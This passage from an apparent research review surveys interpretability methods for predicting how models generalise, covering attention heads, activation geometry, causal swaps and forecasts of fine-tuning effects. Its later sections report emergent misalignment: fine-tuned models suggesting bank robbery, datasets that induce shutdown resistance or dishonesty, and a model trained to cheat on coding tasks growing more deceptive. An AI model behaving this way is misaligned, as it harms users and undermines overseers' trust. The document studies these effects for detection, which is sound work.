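
Here the researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that attends to the main auxiliary just before the model writes the question. It had to give that word more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Of those 59, 76% generalised hierarchically (the precision), and 85% of all the hierarchical models had such a head (the recall).

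These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models (67%) were hierarchical, so a precision of 76% is only modestly better than guessing that every model is hierarchical. The absence of the head was more informative, as only about 8 of the 20 models without one were hierarchical. In cross-validation, which repeatedly held out a fifth of the models, the AUROC was 0.76. Training settings can't explain this result, because the models differed essentially only in their random seeds.

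The head is also hard to interpret, because the main auxiliary is the first auxiliary in every training sentence. A head that finds the first auxiliary would pass the test just as well as one that finds the main auxiliary, so familiar data cannot show which one this head finds. This may partly explain why the head predicts less precisely than the hierarchical heads in the parentheses models.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) illustrates the same problem with an imaginary translation model. If every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to male doctors could be detecting either the profession or the gender. Only a neuron that detects the profession would suggest that the model is relying on a stereotype. An interpretation can therefore be underspecified in the same way as the model's rule, and the remedy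 is again to find inputs for which the two readings predict different activations.

### A head can predict a rule and work against it

The hierarchical heads predicted the nesting rule, but this does not show that they carry it out. Li and colleagues tested the heads' causal role by forcing every head in a parentheses model to attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removes violation tracking and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

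The ablation lowered the nesting score in models with violation-detecting heads, as one would expect if those heads help to check nesting, but raised it in models with sign-matching heads. The sign-matching heads were therefore suppressing the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted just as well that a model had learned it. Ablating one head at a time produced the same pattern, as did replacing each head's attention with its average over the new strings.

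One possible reason is that every new string in the table above has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so its last symbol is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends to the other non-violating symbols instead of the violations that should lead the model to reject the string. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on new data.

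This result depends on sorting the heads by what they do on the new strings, which a developer could not do in advance. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to lower the nesting score for both types. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can predict a rule while working against it, but not that most heads a developer would find beforehand behave this way. In the question models, the main-auxiliary heads predicted the rule, but ablating them changed the average score by less than one percentage point.

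A developer who strengthened sign-matching heads to encourage nesting could discourage it instead. Li and colleagues still treat prediction as a worthwhile goal in its own right, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that causal methods are needed to specify when predictive success should carry over to new conditions. In support of the causal approach, Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role in language models predicted errors on new inputs better than features without one.

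A component that seems unnecessary when ablated on familiar data may still determine what the model does on new data. Equalising attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, even in models where it had a large effect on new ones. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, which is partly to be expected because the effects on familiar strings were too small to vary much. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between familiar and new strings to backup mechanisms, which make up for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones.

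### Predicting transfer from the shape of activations

The attention patterns in these experiments are specific to one rule, so researchers have to know the rule before they can look for them. Researchers can instead measure general properties of a model's activations and find which ones correlate with good generalisation. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov et al., 2026) compares this to how doctors used cholesterol as a sign of heart disease before they understood the mechanism.

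They studied image classifiers, using the activations just before the final classification step. The activations for all the images in one class, such as cats, form a cloud of points. One property of the cloud is how many directions it spreads out in. A common measure of this is the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

where the variances are those along the cloud's principal directions. A cloud with variances of 4, 4 and 4 has a participation ratio of 144/48 = 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the total spread is the same but the ratio falls to 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is along one direction.

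Chou and colleagues mainly used two related measures that give more weight to the points that matter for telling classes apart. Effective dimension, D, is a version of the number of directions. Utility, U, runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has squeezed the clouds without making the classes correspondingly easier to separate. Together with R, the size of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, they determine how separable P classes are:

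N = P × D / (U × (1 + 1/R²))

N is the number of dimensions that a random projection of the activations needs for a straight boundary to have an even chance of separating the classes. Lowering the dimension D lowers N, which means the familiar classes are easier to separate. For example, with two classes, R = 1 and U = 0.9, reducing D from 10 to 8 reduces N from about 11.1 to 8.9.

Chou and colleagues found that it also tends to make the network worse at learning new classes. They trained several types of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with many combinations of training settings. Every network correctly classified over 99% of the training images and between 88% and 95% of the test images. They then trained a linear probe on each network's activations to classify images from other classes, and used the probe's accuracy to measure out-of-distribution performance.

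Networks with a low effective dimension and low utility on CIFAR-10 consistently did worse on the new classes. The participation ratio was also a strong predictor, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a weak one. Chou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these networks rely on too narrow a set of features, like a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them, but they have not shown this directly. Untrained networks also have a high dimension, so the comparison makes sense only between networks that do about equally well on familiar images.

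The next test used 20 public network designs trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Each design had an older and a newer version, and the newer one had higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues predicted that whichever version had clearly higher effective dimension and utility would do better on nine other datasets, including flowers, aircraft and skin lesions. They made no prediction if the measures disagreed or the difference was within the margin of error. Their predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

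This comparison makes the geometric measures look more predictive than they were. In the detailed results, the measures favoured the older version for 13 of the 14 designs. Always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67%. The measures did better than this only on Wide ResNet-50, where they favoured the newer version and were right on eight of the nine datasets.

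The measures may also have helped identify when not to make a prediction. The 37% figure corresponds to 67 of all 180 comparisons, which implies that the older and newer versions won about equally often on the six designs without a prediction. But the method did badly on the two largest vision transformers, where it was right on only one of the nine datasets for one model and four for the other. Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, were right between 62% and 76% of the time, so the chosen pair was not special.

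### Which measure works depends on the shift

When Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images of the same ten classes, the best predictor of performance was ordinary test accuracy, not a geometric measure. A low dimension was linked to poor performance only on new classes.

In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) found that the geometry of a network's activations correlated with its accuracy on corrupted images and on newly collected images of the same classes. They saved copies of a network at many points during training. In each copy, they linked every image's activation to its nearest neighbours from the same class and measured the shape of the resulting graph. The graph's overall complexity had a rank correlation of −0.88 with out-of-distribution accuracy, where −1 would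 mean that simpler graphs always went with higher accuracy. The correlation disappeared when they shuffled the class labels or rewired the graph, so it depended on how the network had arranged the classes.

The average length of the activation vectors did just as well as Hazratian and Zia's score, with a correlation of −0.91. High correlations are also easier to get from copies of one network saved during training than from separately trained networks, because many properties change together as training goes on. Hazratian and Zia recommend their score only for choosing between copies from the same training run, which is a narrower task than predicting how a new model will behave.

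Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, argue that two networks can have nearly identical activations at one layer but compute them in different ways, only one of which may still work when the inputs change. They therefore compare circuits rather than activations. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that carries out a particular computation. For each class, they extract the circuit that the network uses in different domains, such as photographs and sketches. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes.

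Suppose the circuits for dogs in photographs and sketches have a similarity of 0.9, and those for horses have a similarity of 0.8. If the two similarities between a dog circuit and a horse circuit are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. The score falls if the network uses a different circuit for dogs in sketches, or if its circuits for dogs and horses become more similar.

Across 48 image classifiers, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with out-of-distribution accuracy, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard methods of comparing activations. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the score will rank classifiers correctly given enough domains, but their main set of images has only four. The proof also assumes that classifiers with higher out-of-distribution accuracy have higher scores, which they support with experiments but don't prove. The higher correlation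 is a good reason to look at routes as well as activations, but it doesn't show whether this score is better than the measures Chou and colleagues used, which were not among the three standard methods.

### From many small models to one large one

For all of these methods, researchers found out what to look for by comparing many models whose out-of-distribution behaviour they could measure. A company with a new language model has only that model, or a few versions of it, and cannot train hundreds more to find out which attention patterns go with which rule. Chou and colleagues partly solve this problem by finding a measure on small networks and then applying it to large ones. Their poor results on the largest vision transformers show that this second step can fail.

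Li and colleagues expect individual attention heads to have less distinct roles in larger models, where random variation between training runs also matters less. Their own models had between 53,000 and 19 million parameters and learned tasks with exact rules. Researchers have much less idea which attention pattern would distinguish, say, a model that respects warnings from one that does so only when someone is checking.

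The parentheses experiment was also unusual because anyone who knew both rules could write a string that the two rules classify differently. Running the model on `())(` and similar strings would reveal its rule more reliably than inspecting its attention. Internal evidence is most valuable when developers cannot produce the inputs that matter, or when the model might recognise those inputs as a test. In those cases, developers also cannot easily check whether a pattern that worked on earlier models still works on the new one.

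Evidence against one rule also doesn't establish another. The 18 models that judged new strings by their first symbol had no hierarchical heads, which correctly indicated that they had not learned nesting. A researcher who knew only about the two planned rules would have concluded that these models were counting and predicted that they would accept every new string, but they rejected about 55% of them.

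## Predicting errors by checking whether a known mechanism is running

Li and colleagues needed hundreds of models to find out which attention patterns went with which rule. Another approach needs only one model and has a narrower aim, which is to predict whether the model's answer to a particular input is correct.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, answer it in two stages. They first identify the algorithm that a model uses when it answers familiar questions correctly. Then they check whether the same algorithm is producing the model's answer to an unfamiliar question. If it is, they predict that the answer is right. If the answer seems to come from somewhere else, they predict an error. (A related idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, flags inputs that a model processes in an unusual way, without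 anyone having to know the algorithm.)

### Swapping part of one run into another

The first stage uses interchange interventions, which Geiger and colleagues also used on their sentence-comparison networks. Researchers copy internal values from the model's run on one input (the source) into its run on another (the base). Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps in which the model's output matches what a proposed algorithm predicts.

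The hard part is knowing what to replace. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) illustrates this with a network that has two neurons in its middle layer. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output true only if both are 1. In practice, it outputs true if the two neurons' values add up to more than 1.8.

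| Run | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: inputs 0 and 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source: inputs 1 and 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Base, with the source's first neuron | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base, with the source's value along (0.94, 0.34) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

If the network stores each input separately and then combines them, copying the stored first input from the source run into the base run should change the base's first input from 0 to 1 and make the answer true. Copying the first neuron's value does not do this, because each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs. The network instead stores the first input along the direction (0.94, 0.34), and copying the value along that direction gives the predicted answer. The edited activation matches the source exactly because the two runs have the same second input.

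Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) finds such directions automatically, and can swap along several at once. If the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap is:

new activation = (I − QᵀQ) × base activation + QᵀQ × source activation

Multiplying by QᵀQ keeps only the part of an activation that lies along those directions. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so multiplying by I − QᵀQ keeps everything else. DAS tries swaps on many pairs of inputs and adjusts Q in small steps to bring the outputs closer to those the algorithm predicts. The model's weights stay fixed. Huang and colleagues trained Q on 10,000 pairs of questions that the model had answered correctly.

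### Is 12 between 5 and 15?

One of their tasks, PriceTag, asks whether an item's price lies between two others. If the item costs 12 dollars and the bounds are 5 and 15, the answer is yes. The task comes from Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, who considered four algorithms that the language model Alpaca might be using:

| Algorithm | What the model would store in this example | Highest IIA |
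|---|---|---|
| Lower check | 12 is above 5 | 0.90 |
| Lower and upper checks | 12 is above 5; 12 is below 15 | 0.86 |
| Distance from the midpoint | The midpoint, 10 | 0.70 |
| Bounds as a unit | The interval from 5 to 15 | 0.72 |

All four algorithms always give the right answer, so Alpaca's correct answers could not show which one it used. The results of the swaps fit the two algorithms based on checks better than the other two. With random directions in place of the learned ones, IIA was about 0.5 for the two based on checks and 0.6 for the others.

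DAS is flexible enough to find apparent structure by chance. When Wu and colleagues applied it to a network with random weights, IIA reached 69%, close to the 66% from always predicting the most common answer. They then tested whether the directions still worked in new conditions. Alpaca's directions kept an IIA of at least 83% with new price brackets, irrelevant text before the question, and answers of "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". The random network's IIA fell to zero on these tests.

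Huang and colleagues used the algorithm with both checks for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a more recent model from Meta. They located each check along a single direction at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price. The lower check was in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12.

### Two ways to predict an error

The first predictor, counterfactual simulation, tests the checks from a new question by copying them into familiar ones. Suppose the model answers yes when asked whether a price of 12 is between 5 and 15. If it used the two checks, both must have passed. To test the lower check, the researchers copy it from this run into one where the model correctly answered no because the item was too cheap, such as when asked whether 3 is between 5 and 15. This should turn the no into a yes. To test the upper check, they do the same with an item that was too expensive, such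 as one priced at 18.

They repeat this with many familiar questions, and the score is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. If 19 out of 20 do, the score is 0.95 and the new answer is probably right. Another version uses the probability of the expected words instead of counting answers.

Now suppose the prices are in lira. The correct answer is the same, but changing the currency sign lowers the model's accuracy on such questions from 96% to 91%. If the model answers no, exactly one check should have failed, since a price cannot be both too low and too high. The researchers copy each check into a question to which the model correctly answered yes, such as whether 10 dollars is between 5 and 15. If neither check turns the yes into a no, something else probably produced the answer, so it gets a low score, which marks it as a likely error.

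This procedure can miss errors that occur while the mechanism is running. If the lira sign made the model compute the lower check incorrectly, copying the failed check would still turn yes into no, and the wrong answer would get a high score. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of error could happen. On questions that Alpaca got wrong, IIA still reached 0.71, compared with 0.88 on questions it got right. They concluded that Alpaca seemed to be using the same mechanism in both cases.

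The second predictor, value probing, needs no swaps once DAS has found the directions. It trains a linear classifier to tell passed checks from failed ones, using only questions that the model answered correctly. On a new question, the score is the higher of the classifier's probabilities for "passed" and "failed", so a 97% chance that the check passed gives a score of 0.97. A score as low as 0.55 suggests that the model has not computed the check in its usual way.

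### Results on five tasks

Huang and colleagues compared their predictors with two common alternatives. The first is a confidence score, the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer. The second is an ordinary correctness probe, a linear probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, here using the activation at the last token of the prompt.

Besides PriceTag, there were four tasks:

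- **IOI** (indirect object identification): the model reads a sentence such as "William and Elizabeth were at school. William gave a computer to" and names the person mentioned only once. The key internal variable is whether that name came first or second.
- **RAVEL:** the model names the country that a city is in.
- **MMLU:** the model answers multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers assume only that it stores the position of the option it has chosen.
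- **UnlearnHP:** the model has instructions to pretend that it knows nothing about Harry Potter, and must not name the book that a passage comes from.

All the predictors learned only from familiar questions. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the table gives the AUROC for telling them apart. The confidence score is the probability of the first words, and the score for counterfactual simulation is the share of successful swaps.

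| Task | Inputs | Confidence score | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Familiar | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| | Lira | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| | Typos | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| IOI | Familiar | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| | Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| | Reworded | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| RAVEL | Familiar | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
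| | Japanese template | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| | Examples all from one country | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| MMLU | Familiar | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| | New option labels | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| | Distracting option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| UnlearnHP | Familiar | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| | Longer passage | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| | Reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

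On familiar inputs, the ordinary probe did almost as well as counterfactual simulation, averaging 0.88 against 0.90. On the shifted inputs, the probe's average fell to 0.71, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.86. A developer who compared the two only on familiar inputs would have had little reason to prefer counterfactual simulation, even though it was much more reliable on the shifted ones.

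Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% over earlier methods. The figure matches the difference between 0.86 and the 0.72 average of the confidence score, the best single alternative, so it is a gain of nearly 14 AUROC points. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts. The largest exception was the longer Harry Potter passages, where a confidence score based only on the words containing the answer reached 0.93. If a developer had somehow picked the best alternative for every shift, those alternatives would have averaged 0.80 and the gain would have been about 6 points.

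About half of the gain came from the probe's location, and the rest came from the swaps. An ordinary correctness probe averaged 0.71 on shifted inputs when trained at the last token and 0.78 when trained at the location of the causal variable.

The advantage of counterfactual simulation over the confidence score also grew with the size of the shift. In one version of RAVEL, the prompt gave two example cities, both from the same country, before asking about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time and the confidence score had an AUROC of 0.90. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score's AUROC fell to 0.69. Counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.93 in both cases.

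### What the method needs beforehand

Researchers have to propose an algorithm before they can use DAS to look for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". Huang and colleagues used algorithms that earlier research had proposed and tested, and they acknowledge this dependence on prior knowledge as a limitation.

Anyone who knows the whole algorithm for PriceTag can check the model's answer by comparing the three prices, so they don't need to look inside the model. The method is more useful when people know only part of the algorithm. For example, someone might know that a model recalls a city's country and then writes it down, but not know which country the city is in.

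On PriceTag and IOI, where the algorithms are well understood, counterfactual simulation averaged 0.89 on shifted inputs, compared with 0.71 for the best single alternative. The gain was smaller on the other three tasks, the more useful cases, where the averages were 0.85 and 0.77. On MMLU, knowing only that the questions were multiple choice gave no advantage on familiar inputs and mixed results on shifted ones.

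The method also needs verified examples, meaning familiar questions on which researchers have checked the model's answer. Unlike the ordinary probe, it does not need examples of mistakes, which helps when mistakes are rare or expensive to collect. However, it takes more computation, because each prediction requires a separate run of the model for every familiar question used in the swaps. Value probing avoids these extra runs but averaged only 0.75 on shifted inputs.

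A high IIA can still be misleading about what the model has learned. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied a network that judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word. Swaps gave a perfect IIA for a variable recording whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". Further analysis showed that the network was storing the identities of the two words at that location, with no separate record of the relation between them. Someone who assumed the network computed this relation might expect it to recognise the relation between words it had never seen together, but the swaps don't show that it can.

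All ten shifts changed details that should not affect the answer, such as currency signs and spelling. Huang and colleagues also kept the instructions clear and discarded the few responses in which the model had misunderstood the task. Their experiments therefore tested whether a model still carries out a task correctly in unfamiliar conditions, not whether it would start pursuing a different goal. There is also no agreed algorithm to check for in a behaviour such as respecting warnings.

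### An input built to fool a counting mechanism

Knowing a mechanism can also help researchers find an input on which it will fail. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives text as tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit.

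In the main example, lines are up to 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum" with a full stop, would need ten more characters including the space before it, so the model should start a new line. It gave the newline a probability of 0.79.

The researchers found that early attention heads build up a count of the characters since the previous newline, and other heads then compare it with the line width. As the count increases, the activations move along a twisting curve mostly within six dimensions. The model therefore doesn't store the count along a single direction, even though a linear probe could read it almost perfectly.

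Two experiments supported this account. Ablating those six dimensions strongly affected the model's predictions only when the next token was a newline. Replacing the stored count with the average activation for a different count also changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues then looked at the counting heads in other kinds of text. Heads that normally attended from one newline to the previous one sometimes attended to "@@" instead. This marker appears in records of changes to code, where it makes sense to start counting from somewhere other than the newline. The researchers guessed that the marker might disrupt the same heads in ordinary prose. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to the marker as well as to the previous newline, and the model no longer reliably predicted the newline.

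The researchers tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places to see how specific the effect was. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the most likely token. A few badly disrupted the newline prediction, and most of these came from code or separators. Pairs that distracted the counting heads more tended to reduce the newline's probability more. The marker also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two pieces of text was longer.

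Predicting a failure is a stronger test of an interpretation than explaining one already found. But this is a single example, and the sweep of 180 pairs would have found the weakness without any knowledge of attention. The internal evidence was valuable because it gave the researchers a reason to try inserting characters like these.

A description of a mechanism can also stop working outside the range where researchers found it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) measured how closely a model's activations followed an idealised version of the counting curve. The fit was good for counts of 20 to 150, with an R² of 0.69 (1 is a perfect fit), but R² fell to 0.18 for counts of 20 to 300.

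A closer fit to the curve did not guarantee better line-breaking. Within the original range, a copy of the model fine-tuned to follow the curve fitted it better than a copy fine-tuned on line-breaking (0.93 against 0.73), but made larger line-breaking errors on average (7.3 characters against 4.6).

### Does a predictive interpretation have to be causally faithful?

An interpretation is causally faithful if the parts it identifies produce the behaviour in the way it describes. Huang and colleagues think predictions should be based on such parts. Li and colleagues think an interpretation can be worth having even if it isn't causally faithful, because the aim is to predict what the model will do with new inputs rather than how it will respond to edits.

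The argument for causal faithfulness is that a pattern the model does not use may stop tracking its behaviour when conditions change. Many patterns correlate with correct answers on familiar inputs, and we can't tell from those inputs which correlations will hold on new ones. In the IOI task, a correctness probe on activations outside the causal variables had an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar names. On Chinese names, its AUROC fell to 0.54, barely better than chance, while the same kind of probe on the causal variable kept an AUROC of 0.81.

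The case for settling for prediction is that a model's rule can leave reliable traces in parts of the network that do not carry it out, such as the attention heads that predicted the nesting rule while suppressing it. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to tolerance for painkillers through correlations alone. They add that interventions can also mislead. Editing a gene can activate a protein that suppresses tumours, so researchers may unintentionally select cells in which that protein is defective. Ablating part of a network may likewise disturb unrelated processes.

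*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* takes the causal side, but its argument challenges both sides. It distinguishes evidence that two things are correlated, evidence about what happens after an edit, and evidence about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Researchers often draw conclusions of the third kind from evidence of the first two. A successful swap therefore shows more than a correlation, but it may not support every conclusion researchers want to draw from it.

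The two groups disagree partly because they predict different things. Li and colleagues predict which rule a model has learned by comparing it with others trained in similar ways. A side effect of learning a rule can be good evidence that a model has learned it, if the two usually occur together. Huang and colleagues predict whether one model will get a particular question right. A side effect that is present in every run of the model is useless for this, however strongly it is associated with the rule.

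Even in Huang and colleagues' results, a causal role is neither sufficient nor always necessary for predicting errors well. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly on shifted inputs, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. With ordinary correctness probes, the causal variables predicted errors better than the background variables on seven of the ten shifts. The background variables did clearly better on the reworded IOI questions (0.75 against 0.67) and negligibly better on two other shifts.

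This comparison cannot settle the dispute, because the probes on background variables were already worse on familiar inputs, with an average AUROC of 0.73 against 0.90. A fairer experiment would use pairs of features that predict errors equally well on familiar inputs, where swaps have shown that the model uses only one of the two. The researchers would train the same kind of probe on each feature, record their predictions in advance, and test them on many kinds of shift. They would then repeat the experiment on a collection of models, this time predicting each model's rule.

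In the closest existing comparison, on PriceTag and RAVEL, probes on the causal variable and on the last token were equally accurate on familiar inputs, but probes on the causal variable did better on all four shifts, by 0.02 to 0.10. This is only weak evidence that causal variables predict better under shift, because the last token can carry information from the causal variable to the output and so may also have a causal role. If causal variables also did better than features with no such role, causal tests would be worth the effort even for developers who only want predictions. Otherwise, those developers could choose whichever features had predicted best on earlier shifts.

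## Forecasting what fine-tuning will change

Huang and colleagues predicted the errors of an existing model. Developers also often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on new data, and they want to predict beforehand how this will change its behaviour. Even a small dataset on a single subject can change how the model behaves on subjects it doesn't cover.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used in training Claude Opus 4.7, and that turned out after deployment to have made the model more dishonest. To study many such cases, Ye and colleagues built an automated search and collected 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training data but cause one of eight unwanted behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. They then showed machine-learning researchers 64 of these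 datasets and asked what each would do to a model. The researchers were right 63% of the time and a frontier language model 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

People are therefore poor at predicting side effects from the data, and language models are better at it. Interpretability researchers hope to improve on both by examining how the data interacts with the model's activations.

### Emergent misalignment

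Researchers found the best-known side effect of fine-tuning by accident. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Jan Betley had trained a model on insecure code for other research. When he happened to ask the model whether it was aligned, it answered that it was misaligned. Betley and his colleagues followed up with a dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contains a security vulnerability. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on this dataset, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

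Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, and slightly more so with the subtle ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

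Control models trained on correct answers to the same questions, or on secure code, did not become misaligned, so neither the subject matter nor fine-tuning itself can explain the effect.

The amount of emergent misalignment depends heavily on the model and the data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared fine-tuning on insecure code with fine-tuning on secure code in four large models from the GPT and Qwen families, using 240 answers from each version to open-ended questions. The insecure code reduced alignment in all four. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites earlier work in which insecure code produced no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by another group in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time.

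The effect surprised researchers because the code dataset contains no requests for malice. A model could fit the data either by learning only to write insecure code or by becoming an assistant that harms its users. Both rules give the same answers on every training example but different answers to a question about making money, so this is another case of underspecification. Training moved many models at least part of the way towards the second rule.

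### Personas inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for what fine-tuning on bad data had changed inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the model's middle layer, using text from its original training, and obtained 2.1 million features. Then they ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.

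This left 1,000 candidate features. To find out which had a causal role, the researchers steered the original model along each one and measured how often it gave misaligned answers. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They then kept the ten features with the strongest effect and read the texts that activated each one most.

The strongest of the ten features is called the "toxic persona" feature because it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, such as long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

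The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes that advice more likely, including characters who would give it, and this also strengthens those characters' other habits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the first part of this account. It found that directions for several traits appear early in the original training of the language model OLMo-3, and that these early directions can still steer the finished model.

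Two further results fit the same explanation. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer, so the model probably already had a representation of the misaligned character. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their chain of thought. The researchers also found that the effect is easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment close to zero, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. If the model had learned only a habit about code, health advice should not have helped so much.

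The toxic persona feature can also be used to detect misaligned models. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models in the study from the aligned ones (an AUROC of 1.0). However, the researchers had picked the feature for its effects on some of the same models, which makes this result less impressive.

A stronger result came from datasets that mixed good and bad examples, where the feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad. The model's answers showed no misalignment until the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

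Wang and colleagues call this a relatively easy case. They already knew how the models misbehaved, the misbehaviour was common, and the fine-tuning was brief. The method also required a fine-tuned model to compare with the original, so it could give early warning of misbehaviour but couldn't predict it before fine-tuning began.

### Scoring a dataset before training

Researchers can forecast how fine-tuning will change a model's character traits by using persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activation space that represents a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To find it, researchers write some system prompts that tell the model to show the trait and others that tell it to avoid the trait, then collect its answers to the same questions under both kinds of prompt.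 They discard answers that are incoherent or don't follow the system prompt, and average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers in each group. The persona vector is the average for the answers that show the trait minus the average for those that avoid it.

To score a training example, she compares the answer in the dataset with the answer the model would have given anyway:

projection difference = v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

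Here v is the persona vector, x is the prompt, y is the dataset's answer and y′ is the model's own answer before fine-tuning. The function a gives the average activation over an answer. A dataset's score is the average of its examples' scores.

Suppose the vector for evil is v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). A dataset contains dangerous medical advice with an average activation of (5, 1, 5), whose projection onto v is 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. The model's own, sensible answer has an activation of (2, 1, 1), whose projection is 2. The table adds two more examples.

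| Training example | Dataset's answer | Model's own answer | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | 7.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| A villain's speech for a story | 7.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| A recipe | 1.4 | 2.0 | −0.6 |

The villain's speech projects as far along the evil direction as the medical advice does. But the model would have written something similar anyway, so training on the speech should change the model little. The dataset's score is the average of the last column, about 1.7, and nearly all of it comes from the medical advice.

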